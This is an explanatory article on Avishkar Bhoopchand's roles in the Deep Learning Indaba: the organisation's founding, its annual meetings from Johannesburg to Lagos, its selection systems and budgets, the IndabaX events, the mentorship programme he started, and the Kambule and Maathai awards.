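# Avishkar Bhoopchand and the Deep Learning Indaba

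## Who founded the Indaba, and when Bhoopchand joined

The Deep Learning Indaba (the Indaba) is a volunteer-run organisation that works to strengthen machine learning and artificial intelligence (AI) in Africa. Its annual week-long meeting has the same name. The first meeting took place in Johannesburg in September 2017. The 2025 meeting, in Rwanda, drew 988 people in person, according to the Deep Learning Indaba's *DLI Impact Report 2025* (2026). In Zulu, an indaba is a gathering where people share news, discuss matters that concern their community and give advice. The organisers chose the name for that spirit of coming together, according to the Deep Learning Indaba's *About Us*.

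Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program gets better at a task by finding patterns in examples, rather than by following rules written by a programmer. Deep learning is machine learning with deep neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple connected computing units. Engineering News, in *Indaba seeks to strengthen Africa's machine learning expertise*, credited these networks with the advances at the time in synthetic speech, translation and object recognition. NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), abbreviated as NIPS until 2018, is one of the field's leading research conferences.

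Avishkar Bhoopchand is a South African research engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. He has held many posts in the Indaba but was almost certainly not a founder in the ordinary sense. Eight other people organised the first meeting, and he appears in the leadership from the second.

### From a conversation at NIPS to a name

The fullest account of the founding comes from two of the founders, Ulrich Paquet and Stephan Gouws, whom Herman Engelbrecht interviewed for *The Deep Learning Indaba Report* after attending the first meeting. South Africans in machine learning had for some time wanted their country to host the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's big conferences. At NIPS at the end of 2016, Paquet and Shakir Mohamed, both research scientists at DeepMind, discussed the idea again and decided to organise something in 2017.

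According to the news site iAfrica, the two had become close friends while studying, and their motive came from international AI conferences where they were often among the only Africans present. Gouws dates their talks slightly later, to early 2017. Paquet's date is probably the better one, since he was one of the two people talking, and *Together We Build African Artificial Intelligence* (Mohamed, Paquet and Moorosi, 2019) also places the first thought of the project at the end of 2016.

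They soon gave up on importing a conference. Paquet objected that people "parachute in and out" of such events without investing in education, and Gouws thought visiting experts would leave little expertise behind. A summer school would do more for the people who stayed. But Paquet also wanted the intensity of NIPS, with its poster sessions, debates and parties, so they planned a mixture of summer school and conference.

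In January or February 2017, Paquet e-mailed Benjamin Rosman of South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), and within a day the two were working out what to do. In February, Mohamed asked Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, for money, and Hassabis was very supportive. Nando de Freitas, another DeepMind scientist, joined the discussion that month, by Gouws's account. *Strengthening African Machine Learning* (Mohamed, 2017), the organisers' report on the first meeting, also dates the start of planning to February, and names DeepMind as the largest sponsor. Gouws suggested the name "Deep Learning Indaba", and the group registered a web domain.

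The organisers originally planned a small event, aimed more at South Africa than at Africa as a whole. On their website, they announced a series of master classes for South African researchers and technologists, and said they aimed to fully support 50 students (Deep Learning Indaba, 2017). Paquet recalled that the original plan was for 40. Then more than 700 people applied, and the organisers looked for the largest lecture hall they could find.

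### The eight organisers of 2017

Mohamed's report, which came out in November 2017, gives the organising team by name:

| Main employer in 2017 | Organisers |
|---|---|
| CSIR | Nyalleng Moorosi; Benjamin Rosman, who also lectured at the University of the Witwatersrand; Vukosi Marivate, who was also a visiting researcher there |
| DeepMind | Ulrich Paquet and Shakir Mohamed |
| Google | Stephan Gouws |
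| University of the Witwatersrand | Richard Klein |
| Stellenbosch University | Willie Brink |

Bhoopchand is not among them. Nor is he on the five-member advisory board of de Freitas, Bubacarr Bah, Bonolo Mathibela, Ben Herbst and George Konidaris. Engelbrecht prints the same thirteen names, and so does the Deep Learning Indaba's *Organising Committee* page on the 2017 website. All three lists presumably go back to the organisers, so they don't independently confirm one another. Somebody revised the web page after the meeting but did not add Bhoopchand. The revision is evident because the page lists Marivate as holding a chair at the University of Pretoria and Moorosi as working for Google in Ghana, posts that neither has in the November 2017 report.

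Writers who use the word "founder" apply it to people in the table. The Royal Society calls Mohamed a founder and trustee of the Indaba, and TIME's *Shakir Mohamed* says he co-founded it in 2017. iAfrica credits Mohamed and Paquet together. The author's note to Marivate's *Go Tsamaya Ke Go Bona*, a column on the University of Pretoria's site, describes Marivate as a founder too. There seems to be no agreed list of founders, and one could argue for including others. De Freitas was in the talks by February, and Paquet mentions that Konidaris had been thinking along the same lines. But even a definition broad enough to include the whole advisory board would leave Bhoopchand out.

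He may still have helped in a smaller way. The Deep Learning Indaba's *Programme* for 2017 includes six practicals, which are supervised coding sessions where participants build and test models after a lecture. It names the lecturers, who do not include Bhoopchand, but lists no names for the practicals. Mohamed writes that the organisers struggled to find student tutors for these sessions, but does not name the tutors. The teaching material is public in the Deep Learning Indaba's code repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing software. These sources do not show whether Bhoopchand taught or wrote practicals in 2017.

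### When Bhoopchand came in

The best argument that Bhoopchand joined earlier is his own recollection of the first summer school. In *Leading a movement to strengthen machine learning in Africa* (2022), a DeepMind interview about his work, he says, "We expected 30 or so students". Taken alone, the "we" suggests that he was there when the school was planned.

This is weak evidence, however, because any long-standing member would say "we" when describing an organisation's past. In the same answer, he describes himself as an organiser and steering committee member, and he takes credit for starting only the mentorship programme. His figure of 30 is also lower than Paquet's 40 and the website's 50, which would fit someone retelling a story he had heard from colleagues, though he may also have misremembered the number after five years.

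Others have described him in the same terms. INFORMS's *Deep Learning Indaba* (2022), an article in a magazine for operations researchers, introduces him as a steering committee member. iAfrikan's *Leadership And Collaboration In AI* (2024), the page for a podcast devoted to him, praises his "participation" in the Indaba and his part in running the 2023 meeting. A page like this would be a likely place to call him a co-founder, but it does not, and no reliable source appears to do so.

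Bhoopchand probably joined the Indaba in the months after its first meeting. In November 2017 Mohamed wrote that the committee would expand greatly and that the organisers planned to announce the new members at the end of the year. Bhoopchand taught at the second meeting, in Stellenbosch in September 2018. The official programme lists him with Gouws and Paquet on all five practicals, from the basics of machine learning on the opening day to reinforcement learning later in the week.

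Mohamed and colleagues list Bhoopchand in their March 2019 report on that meeting as a member of the Indaba Abantu, the volunteer steering group that leads the organisation (*abantu* is Zulu for "people"). By then the group had thirteen members. Eight were the 2017 organisers, and the newcomers were Bhoopchand, Kathleen Siminyu, Muthoni Wanyoike, Daniela Massiceti and Herman Kamper.

This evidence doesn't give the day or month Bhoopchand joined, but it shows that he was one of the first five people to enter the leadership after the founders. Other people made the decisions in 2017 to hold a summer school and to call it an indaba.

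### An engineer among researchers

The eight organisers were all researchers or university lecturers, whereas Bhoopchand had spent much of his working life building software. He grew up in Cape Town and took his first degree in computer science at the University of Cape Town. A lecturer there showed his class a six-legged robot that had taught itself to walk through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and adjusts to the rewards it gets. He told DeepMind that he couldn't stop thinking about it. But machine learning was barely a career option in South Africa at the time, and like many of his fellow students he went into finance.

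He stayed there for six years as a software engineer, and says he learned a lot about designing large, robust systems that do what their users need. When deep learning began to take off, he started with online courses. He then studied for a master's degree in computational statistics and machine learning at University College London on a scholarship, before joining DeepMind. In a short biography for the Deep Learning Indaba, he says he works mainly on the technical side of research projects, balancing software engineering and research.

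Two of his jobs at the Indaba require this background. He teaches people to write working code, as he did in Stellenbosch, and he works on Baobab, an open-source web application that organisers of large AI meetings use to take applications and select participants. It is hosted on GitHub with the Indaba's other code. The need for such software was clear early on. The 2018 meeting attracted 1,298 applications, and Mohamed and colleagues reported afterwards that they had too few reviewers and would also have to improve the tool. Bhoopchand chaired the Baobab committee in 2025.

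Bhoopchand's time in finance may have mattered too, though this is more speculative. Mohamed's 2017 report describes a similar pattern among the first applicants, most of whom seemed to leave for industry after a master's degree rather than go on to research. Bhoopchand had left earlier and returned to research, which is useful experience for the student advice scheme he later set up.

### Steering group, company and trustees

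For its first year and a half, the Indaba was not a legal entity. Mohamed wrote in 2017 that it was "not an officially established organisation". Sponsors' money went through a project account at the University of the Witwatersrand, and the university also handled contracts and insurance. In their report on the 2018 meeting, Mohamed and colleagues said the Indaba urgently needed a legal body, partly to make fundraising easier, and mentioned that the law firm Baker McKenzie had offered free help.

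The company was incorporated in the same month as that report, on 15 March 2019, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEP LEARNING INDABA LIMITED (11885226)*, which lists it as a private company limited by guarantee without share capital. Instead of shareholders, such a company has members who promise to pay a set sum towards its debts if it closes. The Deep Learning Indaba's *Yebetumi* (2024), its annual report for 2023, records that the company is also a registered charity in England and Wales.

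TIME dates the founding to 2017, and the organisers also treat the first meeting, in Johannesburg, as their beginning. Bhoopchand might count as a founder only if the founding were dated from the creation of the company, when he was already in the steering group. Even then, his membership of the group wouldn't show that he helped set up the company.

Bhoopchand is not a trustee either. The organisation says that the Indaba Abantu leads it, an advisory board guides its thinking, and the trustees oversee the formal and legal side. The Charity Commission uses stronger terms for every charity on its register, describing trustees as the people responsible for controlling the charity's work, management and administration. Its page *Trustees DEEP LEARNING INDABA LIMITED* lists four trustees, Mohamed (the chair), Paquet, Siminyu and Marivate. It dates Mohamed's and Paquet's appointments to September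 2023 and Siminyu's to November 2023.

In 2025 the Deep Learning Indaba listed eight people on its executive board. It labelled the same four people "Trustee", but not Bhoopchand, Amal Rannen-Triki, Emily Muller or Bruno Ssekiwere. Muller and Ssekiwere have since become trustees, and Marivate is no longer one, according to the Deep Learning Indaba's *2026 Organisers*. Bhoopchand is still not a trustee, though he chairs the operations committee, which includes both Muller and Ssekiwere. He influences how the Indaba runs from year to year, but the trustees are legally responsible for the charity.

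His known roles, in order of date, are these:

- 2018: teaches the five practicals in Stellenbosch with Gouws and Paquet. He is in the Indaba Abantu by the time of the report on that meeting, in March 2019.
- During the pandemic, and before August 2022: starts the mentorship programme, to keep the community engaged. He gives no exact year.
- 2022: serves on the steering committee.
- 2023: general co-chair of the annual meeting, in Ghana.
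- 2025: chair of the Baobab committee and member of the executive board, without being a trustee. He also advises the mentorship programme and belongs to the communications committee.
- 2026: chair of the operations committee and adviser to the communications committee.

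## The annual meeting, from Johannesburg to Nigeria

The first Indaba ran from 10 to 15 September 2017 at the University of the Witwatersrand. It combined a summer school with a conference, offering five days of lectures and practicals along with poster sessions, sponsors' stands and social events. The organisers have since taken this format to six other countries. The biggest changes have been in how they choose participants and what they spend money on.

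### Choosing 300 people in 2017

Almost 750 people applied. As Mohamed describes it, they rated their own ability in calculus, linear algebra and programming, and wrote a statement about what they hoped to gain. They also sent CVs and supervisors' contact details, but the organisers tried not to look at CVs or ask for references, because they thought these could bias the choice and often revealed little. Three organisers ranked the applicants and sorted them into clear acceptances, clear rejections and borderline cases. Everyone in the first group got a place, and borderline applicants filled the remaining places. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers had priority over master's students, who had priority over undergraduates. At most 70 places could go to people from industry.

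The panel relied on the written statement more than applicants could have known, and Mohamed concedes that this can favour people with strong English. Women made up 26% of attendees, a larger share than among applicants, but the organisers felt that the rushed process had done too little for racial representation.

Almost 300 people came to the 2017 meeting, from 22 African countries and 33 African research institutes. Marivate gives 330, perhaps because he counts speakers and sponsors. The organisers later gave the number of countries as 23, and the share of women as 22% in one place and 23% in another. These discrepancies are minor, but similar ones appear in later years, so most of the Indaba's counts are best read as approximate.

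Eighteen speakers taught a curriculum that began with foundations and ended with current research. Each major topic had a matching practical, and attendees found the practicals hard. The organisers couldn't guarantee reliable internet and had no money for cloud access to graphics processors, the chips that make training deep networks feasible.

Participants presented 157 posters, on subjects from malaria diagnosis and water shortages to the structure of large prime numbers. The invited speakers scored them discreetly and picked 37 prizewinners. The main prizes were two paid trips to NIPS and three graphics processors, and there were 30 books as well. (That makes 35 prizes, so the list probably leaves something out.)

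### What the first meeting cost

The organisers budgeted R1,594,324, or about $118,000, for 350 people. The categories and totals below come from Mohamed, and the last two columns are calculated from them by division and rounded.

| Category | Budget | Share | Per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student support | R313,255 | 20% | R895 |
| Facilities and infrastructure | R133,230 | 8% | R381 |
| Events and catering | R1,147,839 | 72% | R3,280 |
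| Total | R1,594,324 | 100% | R4,555 |

Since fewer than 350 people came, the real cost per head was probably nearer R5,300, if the organisers spent the whole budget. That is still cheap for a week-long meeting, largely because the university supplied lecture theatres and laboratories and waived its fees for financial administration, and the speakers arranged their own travel funding.

Student support was cheap for the less happy reason that most of the 70 students were South Africans who did not have far to come. It covered their travel and accommodation, at no more than about R4,500 each. Mohamed lists 66 South Africans, 10 Batswana, two Malagasy, one Namibian and one Zimbabwean, which adds up to 80, not 70. The simplest explanation is that 66 is a misprint for 56, but that is a guess.

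The organisers could not afford to bring as many students from outside South Africa as they wanted, and even flights from neighbouring countries were expensive. They also lacked money for speakers' travel, computing and administrative services. They estimated that paying for everything they had left out would have raised the budget to R2.38 million, including travel for 15 international speakers and 30 African students from abroad. They projected R5.5 million for a meeting of 700 people and R64 million for one ten times the original size. The cost per head rises in these projections from about R4,600 to R7,900 and then R18,000, because the organisers would have to fly in more people and the meeting would eventually be too big for any university to host.

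### Stellenbosch and the scoring system

The second meeting, at Stellenbosch University in September 2018, drew 1,298 applications for roughly 500 places, and the organisers accepted 571 (44%). A panel of three could no longer handle them all, so the organisers designed a scoring system, which Mohamed and colleagues describe in detail.

At least two reviewers read each application without seeing the applicant's name, country or institution. They marked four written answers from 1 to 5. These answers carried different weights:

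- why the applicant wanted to attend: 15
- how they would share what they learned: 12
- a favourite paper or other resource: 11
- any research they had done: 11

Experience as a tutor had a weight of 5. Race had a weight of 15 and gender 13, and the system assigned both scores automatically, giving zero to white applicants for race and to men for gender. Field of study and the reviewer's overall impression made up the remaining 18, for a total of 100. So the reviewers were blind to an applicant's identity, but the organisers deliberately included race and gender in the selection to tilt the meeting towards groups underrepresented in the field.

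The committee then grouped applicants by country and career stage, and took the highest scorers in each group until it had filled a rough quota. It aimed for 60% from South Africa and its neighbours and 40% from elsewhere. By career stage, the targets were 30% doctoral students, 30% master's students, 5% undergraduates, 10% academics and postdoctoral researchers, and 15% people from industry. These targets add up to 90%, and the organisers don't explain the remaining 10%.

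Alongside the quotas, the committee promised to fund at least two people from every African country, kept one place for each of the 13 local IndabaX events, and set aside 150 places for academics and industry practitioners who could pay their own way.

For some applicants, the quotas must have mattered far more than the scores. Almost 400 undergraduates applied for a target of about 29 places (5% of 571), while 183 doctoral students applied for a target of about 171. If the committee kept to its targets, it had room for nearly every doctoral student but fewer than one in ten undergraduates. The organisers justified this priority by how important each degree is to a research career, but the rule was harsh on students whose universities taught little of the subject.

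The share of women rose only to 28%. Mohamed and colleagues put the number of African countries represented at 35 in their introduction and 30 in a later chapter, and their account gives no way to tell which is right. Either figure is a clear increase on 2017, but only six countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Sudan, had an appreciable presence. The rest averaged two attendees each, the number the organisers had committed to fund.

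### The 2018 practicals and their budget

Bhoopchand's first documented role at the Indaba was teaching the practicals at Stellenbosch with Gouws and Paquet. The organisers had just singled out the practicals for improvement. Participants' skills had varied widely in 2017, so the organisers split the material into an advanced track and a slower one for newcomers. They also had a much stronger group of tutors, many of whom had attended the year before. How the three teachers divided the work isn't known.

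The second meeting had much more money. Twenty-eight sponsors gave R4,546,414, although the organisers' listed tiers include only 21 of them. Registration brought in another R750,000. That would be R5,000 for each of the 150 paying places, which fits the advertised price of under $400. The total was about R9,300 for each person accepted, roughly double the 2017 budget per head.

Most of the extra money went on getting people there. Student support and travel took 44% of the budget, compared with 20% for student support the year before, while the share for events and catering fell from 72% to 33%. The organisers gave 114 awards covering flights and accommodation and 51 covering accommodation alone, fewer than the 200 sponsored people they had budgeted for.

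### Nairobi to Lagos

In 2019 the Indaba left South Africa for Kenyatta University in Nairobi. The organisers hoped for 700 attendees if the budget allowed, and set a target of 35% women. The Indaba did not meet in 2020 or 2021, during the pandemic. The list of past editions kept by the Deep Learning Indaba (2026) has no entry for either year. In *Building Africa's AI Future Together* (2025), Tejumade Afonja, a general chair in 2025, calls that year's meeting the seventh, which is correct only if both years were skipped.

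| Year | Host | Dates | Applications | Attendance | African countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | University of the Witwatersrand, Johannesburg | 10–15 September | almost 750 | almost 300 | 22 or 23 |
| 2018 | Stellenbosch University | September | 1,298 | more than 500 (571 accepted) | 30 or 35 |
| 2019 | Kenyatta University, Nairobi | – | – | target of 700 | – |
| 2022 | Tunis | – | – | – | – |
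| 2023 | University of Ghana, Accra | 3–9 September | – | – | 36 |
| 2024 | Amadou Makhtar Mbow University, Dakar | 1–7 September | 2,775 | 617 | 37 |
| 2025 | University of Rwanda, Kigali | 17–22 August | 2,974 | 988 | 43 or 47 |
| 2026 | Pan-Atlantic University, Lagos | 2–7 August | – | – | 47 |

Tunis is the least documented of these meetings, and the organisers do not seem to have published a report on it. A few months after it, INFORMS (2022) put attendance at the annual event at more than 600, without tying that figure to Tunis. For Accra, the count of 36 countries comes from iAfrikan's *Deep Learning Indaba, Ghana Accra 2023, Highlight Reel*.

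Better figures exist for Dakar. In its impact report on that year, the Deep Learning Indaba (2025) counted 617 attendees, 40% of them women, and reported awarding 200 full travel scholarships and 317 accommodation grants. As in 2018, applicants had to explain how they would spread what they learned. A few months after that report, in a press release for Kigali, the Deep Learning Indaba (2025) gave the Dakar attendance as over 700. The first figure is more likely to be right, since it is exact and comes from a formal report, while the second comes from publicity for the next meeting.

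The Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report* (2026) gives inconsistent figures for the Kigali meeting, with 47 African countries in some places and 43 in another, and the share of women at both 40% and 44%. It also puts women's participation in Dakar at 50%, while the report for that year put it at 40%. So the share of women may not have fallen between the two meetings.

Places have become harder to get since the 2018 meeting in Stellenbosch, where attendance equalled 44% of applications. The figure was 22% in Dakar and 33% in Kigali. These percentages only approximate acceptance rates, because attendees include speakers and sponsors.

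The mix of students has changed too. The 2018 targets allowed one undergraduate for every six doctoral students, but in Kigali there were 122 undergraduates, 138 master's students and 98 doctoral students. This breakdown is probably incomplete, because the organisers say most attendees were students and these groups make up only 358 of the 988.

The meeting's growth caused problems in Kigali, where people queued a long time for food, portions ran short at peak times and drinking water was hard to find. Some keynotes drew smaller audiences than the organisers expected, partly because so much else was happening at the same time. After repeated trouble with crowding and flow at the poster sessions, the organisers concluded that these needed a fundamental redesign.

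The 2026 meeting took place in Lagos. Marivate, who gave a keynote, describes it in *The Deep Learning Indaba is, and always will be, its people* (vima.co.za, 2026). *Taking Namibia's AI Story to Lagos, Nigeria*, from the Namibia University of Science and Technology, whose staff also attended, reports delegates from 47 African countries and more than 200 poster submissions. Neither article gives a headcount, and no official one seems to have been published, so it is unclear whether the Lagos meeting was bigger than the one in Kigali.

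The Deep Learning Indaba changed its admissions in Lagos, offering general delegates a lottery for paid tickets and taking applications for financial aid separately. In 2017 organisers had judged every student's application on its merits. A lottery is quicker and can't favour fluent writers of English, but organisers lose the control over who attends that the 2018 committee had worked hard to build.

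### What a general chair does

The general chairs oversee one year's meeting. Committees under them, each with its own chair, handle the programme, sponsorship, applications, travel, local arrangements and other tasks. In 2025 the three general chairs also ran the programme committee, so they had a direct say in the content. Three different people took over as general chairs in 2026.

Bhoopchand was general chair in 2023 with Delali Agbenyegah, who signed the welcome message, *YƐbƐtumi* (2023). The title, which was also the meeting's theme, means "we can" in Akan (Twi). Agbenyegah warned participants to expect limited resources and uneven infrastructure, and asked them to find methods suited to African conditions.

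The two had a large meeting to coordinate. The Deep Learning Indaba's *Yɛbɛtumi ("We Can")* announces a week of keynotes, practicals and mentoring, a two-day symposium for African research, and workshops on topics from healthcare to AI policy. Afonja ran applications and selection that year, two years before becoming a general chair herself.

For the organisers, the Accra meeting completed a multi-year plan. The Deep Learning Indaba wrote afterwards that the gathering had now reached all parts of the continent. Bhoopchand deserves some of the credit, but it's hard to say how much because it isn't clear how he and Agbenyegah divided the work.

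### Baobab and the operations committee

The Indaba takes its own applications through Baobab, according to its *General Information*. At two reviews per application, the 2018 meeting required about 2,600 reviews, and the Kigali meeting would have required almost 6,000.

The organisers may have built Baobab in response to their own call for a better tool after the 2018 meeting, but no public source seems to give the project's start date or the reason for it. Mohamed and colleagues write of "the tool that is used", so some tool already existed in 2018, and it may have been an early version of Baobab.

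In 2025, when the meeting had nearly 3,000 applicants, Bhoopchand was the only person listed under Baobab. Other programmers may well contribute, since the code is open, but this is a lot of responsibility for one volunteer. The organisers now also plan to use Baobab's records to follow past participants by country, gender and career stage, and to see how many become organisers.

The 2026 list of organisers has no Baobab committee. Bhoopchand instead chairs the Indaba Operations Committee, whose duties the Deep Learning Indaba does not describe. Its members include the trustees Muller and Ssekiwere, Amal Rannen-Triki, who chairs the Ideathon (a competition for project ideas), and Aya Salama and Rim Allouche, who advise on mentorship and communications. Judging by this membership, the committee probably coordinates work that the separate teams share and that continues from year to year. That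 work may include Baobab.

### Visas, fares and volunteers

In 2018, many attendees struggled to get visas for South Africa, and a contact at the country's Department of Science and Technology began to help only late in the process. One participant asked the organisers to consider how easily most Africans could enter the next host country, because they were spending too much on visa applications. Moving the meeting each year spreads this burden but does not remove it. The travel committee for Lagos included a two-person visa team.

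Fares are the larger expense. The organisers paid for the travel of 70 people in 2017, 114 in 2018, 200 in 2024 and 390 in 2025. The share of attendees they funded rose from about 23% in 2017 to 39% in Kigali in 2025. The grants go only to people who live and study in Africa, which excludes African students at universities elsewhere. In 2025 the Indaba also added a virtual meeting, which more than 200 people joined. In iAfrikan's *Hand in hand in Kigali* (2025), a participant praises it as a way to avoid both visas and travel costs.

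The load on volunteers is harder to measure. Mohamed and colleagues were already worried about it in 2018, when university staff still had to help book travel for speakers and students. The Deep Learning Indaba counts 80 organisers for Dakar, or one for about every eight attendees, and 67 for the much larger Kigali meeting, or one for about every fifteen. The organisers present Kigali as proof of their growing maturity, and they are probably partly right, since accommodation and timekeeping both improved. But they also admit that work on sponsors and prizes overloads one committee at critical moments.

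More than 300 people volunteered to help after the Kigali meeting, but the organisers may lack people with enough experience to run a committee. The next meeting, in 2027, returns to South Africa for what vima.co.za describes as the tenth anniversary. From 2028 countries are to bid to host, which might move some of the work to local teams if the organisers make that a condition of winning.

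## Local events, mentoring and awards

The annual meeting lasts a week and has room for fewer than half of those who apply. The Indaba's volunteers also run a mentorship programme, local events called IndabaX, and awards and grants. Bhoopchand started the mentorship programme. Other people built up IndabaX and the awards, though he has reviewed award nominations and works on software that the Indaba offers to local organisers.

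### IndabaX

Less than three months after the first meeting, the organisers called for volunteers to hold one-day events, named IndabaX, between 26 March and 6 April 2018. Maputle (2017) forwarded the call to an African mailing list on 1 December in *Introducing Deep Learning IndabaX*. Any team on the continent could apply, including people who had missed the Johannesburg meeting, and ten participants were enough. Teams chose their own format and could stream online lectures, invite speakers, discuss local research or run a hackathon (a short contest to build something with a given dataset).

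Applicants sent a proposal of one or two pages with a rough schedule, a budget and a plan for including a wide range of people. The Indaba offered up to R25,000, publicity, and help with planning and finding speakers. Organisers also had to set aside time at each event to discuss how to spread machine learning, and report the discussion to the Indaba.

The organisers chose those two weeks so that local attendees could apply for the Stellenbosch meeting straight afterwards. According to Mohamed and colleagues, the plan didn't work because applications didn't open until 6 April, the last day of the period.

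By 2020, the Deep Learning Indaba had relaxed its rules on the timing of events but tightened those on funding. In that year's call, it allowed events of one to three days at any time of year and asked organisers to aim for at least 35% women. A university had to host each event, with a lecturer to receive and spend the grant, because this made international transfers much simpler. The Indaba also offered organisers the use of Baobab, so the software that Bhoopchand works on already existed under that name by 2020. The university rule seems to have been relaxed since, as the 2024 hosts included a drone company in Niger.

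The size of the grant has hardly changed. R25,000 was worth about $1,850 at the exchange rate implied by the 2017 meeting's budget. The limit was $2,000 in 2020 and still $2,000 in 2024, when the organisers called raising it the programme's main challenge. That is less than $7 per person at a 300-person event, so local teams have to find most of what they need elsewhere.

The number of countries has grown much faster:

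| Year | Countries with an IndabaX |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 13 |
| 2019 | 27 |
| 2021 | 23 or 24 |
| 2022 | nearly 30 |
| 2023 | 36 |
| 2024 | 47 selected, 41 held |
| 2025 | 47 selected, 44 held |

The Deep Learning Indaba's *Our News & Updates* announced events in 24 countries for 2021, but the Indaba's *Empowering Africa's AI Future* later counted 23, so one event probably did not take place.

The 2024 figure is more confusing. The Deep Learning Indaba's *Impact Report 2024* (2025) states that three of the 47 events did not take place, but its country-by-country list shows six that the organisers postponed or never held. Angola's team ran short of money, for example, and Sudan's faced political tensions and organisational problems. That leaves 41 events, one of which took place in January 2025. The remaining 40 fit the figure on the Indaba's website, "at most 40".

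The Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report 2025* (2026) gives the latest figure, 44 events in 2025. The organisers estimate that 6,000 people attended. The estimates for individual countries in 2024 add up to about 7,600, but they are round numbers, so attendance may not have fallen. The report's descriptions of the highlighted 2025 events, in Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana and Uganda, match those of the 2024 events almost word for word, so the organisers may have copied them over by mistake. They hope to reach every African country by 2027.

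Amelia Taylor, a lecturer in AI in Malawi, heard of the Stellenbosch meeting because a colleague happened to forward an e-mail. After attending, she organised the first IndabaX Malawi in 2019 and another in 2021. The 2024 event drew about 150 people to the Malawi University of Business and Applied Sciences, where she taught. Taylor also joined the ten-person committee that the Deep Learning Indaba set up in 2021 to support local organisers. Amal Rannen-Triki led it and Paquet was honorary coordinator. Bhoopchand was not a member, nor was he on the IndabaX committee in 2025.

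A few local events have become substantial conferences. *Preface* (Folorunso, Ogundokun and Oladipo, 2026) reports that IndabaX Nigeria received 176 papers in 2026, nearly twice the about 95 that the main Indaba received in 2025, and accepted 32. The accepted papers appeared in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, a series that publishes many of the field's conference papers. But most of the local events in 2024 drew 200 people or fewer.

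### The mentorship programme

After the 2017 meeting, the organisers recommended more mentoring for students, and attendees kept asking for it. The Stellenbosch meeting included evening sessions on subjects such as writing a research paper. But Mohamed and colleagues admitted afterwards that a programme of long-term, sustainable mentorship "remains elusive".

Bhoopchand started the mentoring programme in 2020, during the pandemic, and it has continued since. In a call for mentors, the Deep Learning Indaba describes it as "short term transactional mentorship", which in practice means one conversation about one task.

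Any active member of the African machine learning community can apply for mentoring in a particular area, according to the Deep Learning Indaba's *Become a Mentee*. Applicants must first complete the preparation required for that area. The team then aims to find a suitable mentor within a week, though it can't guarantee one. The mentor and mentee meet by video for an hour and can arrange a follow-up. Anyone with a deadline should apply at least three weeks ahead. Mentees who need help with several things can apply for a session on each.

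The list of areas from the Deep Learning Indaba falls roughly into two groups:

- **Research:** turning an idea into an experiment, writing a paper or proposal, and preparing a talk or poster.
- **Careers:** writing a CV, applying for degrees, jobs and internships, preparing for interviews, and planning a career.

Mentors choose their areas and how many people they will see each month. Some areas take one or two hours of preparation on top of the call, according to the Deep Learning Indaba's *Become a Mentor*. This modest commitment probably helps with recruitment. The programme had more than 400 mentors by the end of 2024, half of them working in industry.

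The call for mentors is undated but reports more than 450 completed matches. The organisers most likely wrote it during 2023, because the 2024 impact report counts 649 completed sessions since the launch, 157 of them in 2024, which leaves 492 by the end of 2023. The same report gives 955 sign-ups, so about a third had not led to a completed session. Some of those people may have been waiting for a mentor, and others may have dropped out.

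Undergraduates made up 34% of mentees, master's students 24% and doctoral students 9%. The mentorship programme therefore reaches a group that had little access to the 2018 annual meeting, which reserved only 5% of its places for undergraduates.

In 2025 the organisers counted 135 pairs of mentors and mentees: 54 for teams in the Ideathon competition, 20 for authors preparing papers, and about 61 for everyone else. The 157 sessions in 2024 may have included 21 Ideathon teams, so the open part of the programme seems to have shrunk by more than half. The comparison is rough because a pair can meet more than once, but the organisers seem to have shifted mentors towards their own competition and publications.

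Bhoopchand started the programme, but other people have run it for much of its life. Applied Machine Learning Days lists Siobhan Mackenzie Hall, then about to begin a doctorate at Oxford, as its presenter at a 2021 conference. According to the Deep Learning Indaba, Hall and Sedinam Simpson were co-chairs by 2025 and Bhoopchand was an adviser. It isn't clear when he stepped back. Hall, Simpson and their colleagues deserve much of the credit for keeping the programme going.

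Nobody seems to have properly evaluated what mentees gain. The organisers mention mentees who published papers or won scholarships, but they don't say how many, or whether these mentees succeeded because of the mentoring. In the 2024 report, they wrote that they had not yet systematically collected evidence on the Indaba's educational impact.

In a survey after the 2025 meeting, participants said mentoring had helped them find thesis supervisors and choose research directions. But these participants had attended the Indaba, where they could also get advice over breakfast or at their posters, so the survey shows little about the effect of the video calls. A better test would be to ask what happened to everyone who applied, including those who never got a mentor.

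### The Kambule and Maathai awards

The organisers introduced two awards in 2018. The Kambule award is for doctoral theses from African universities in the computational and statistical sciences. It is named after Thamsanqa Kambule, a mathematician who ran Orlando High School in Soweto for 20 years under apartheid's segregated school system and later became the first black professor of mathematics at the University of the Witwatersrand.

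The Maathai award is for individuals, teams and organisations whose work has a practical impact. It is named after Wangari Maathai, who founded the Green Belt Movement, which organised communities in Kenya to plant trees. In 2004 she became the first African woman to win a Nobel Prize.

*Research Excellence and Impact in African Artificial Intelligence* (Dieng, Massiceti and Mohamed, 2019) gives the fullest account of how the judges choose. Doctoral nominees submitted the thesis, the examiners' reports and a letter from an academic who could judge the work. At least one external reviewer assessed each nomination. Dieng, Massiceti and Mohamed, who made up the awards committee, then ranked the candidates and proposed a winner. Members of the advisory board and organisers from outside the awards process checked the decision.

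The "external" reviewers for the Maathai award included Bhoopchand, Marivate, Rosman and Klein, who were outside the awards committee but all belonged to the Indaba Abantu at the time. This review work is Bhoopchand's only documented role in the awards.

The 2019 Kambule winner was Marcellin Atemkeng of Rhodes University in South Africa. His thesis was on radio interferometry, in which astronomers combine signals from many antennas to get the detail of a much larger telescope. This produces huge amounts of data. Averaging the signals over time and frequency shrinks the data but causes problems in the final image, and Atemkeng developed compression methods that need little computation and lose less information. The reviewers thought his work could affect the design of the Square Kilometre Array, a giant radio telescope partly in South Africa. By 2025 he was chairing the awards committee.

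Olubayo Adekanmbi won the Maathai award that year for founding Data Science Nigeria, which runs training camps and student competitions. It also distributes a hard drive holding 10,000 selected teaching videos, which is useful where internet is slow or expensive.

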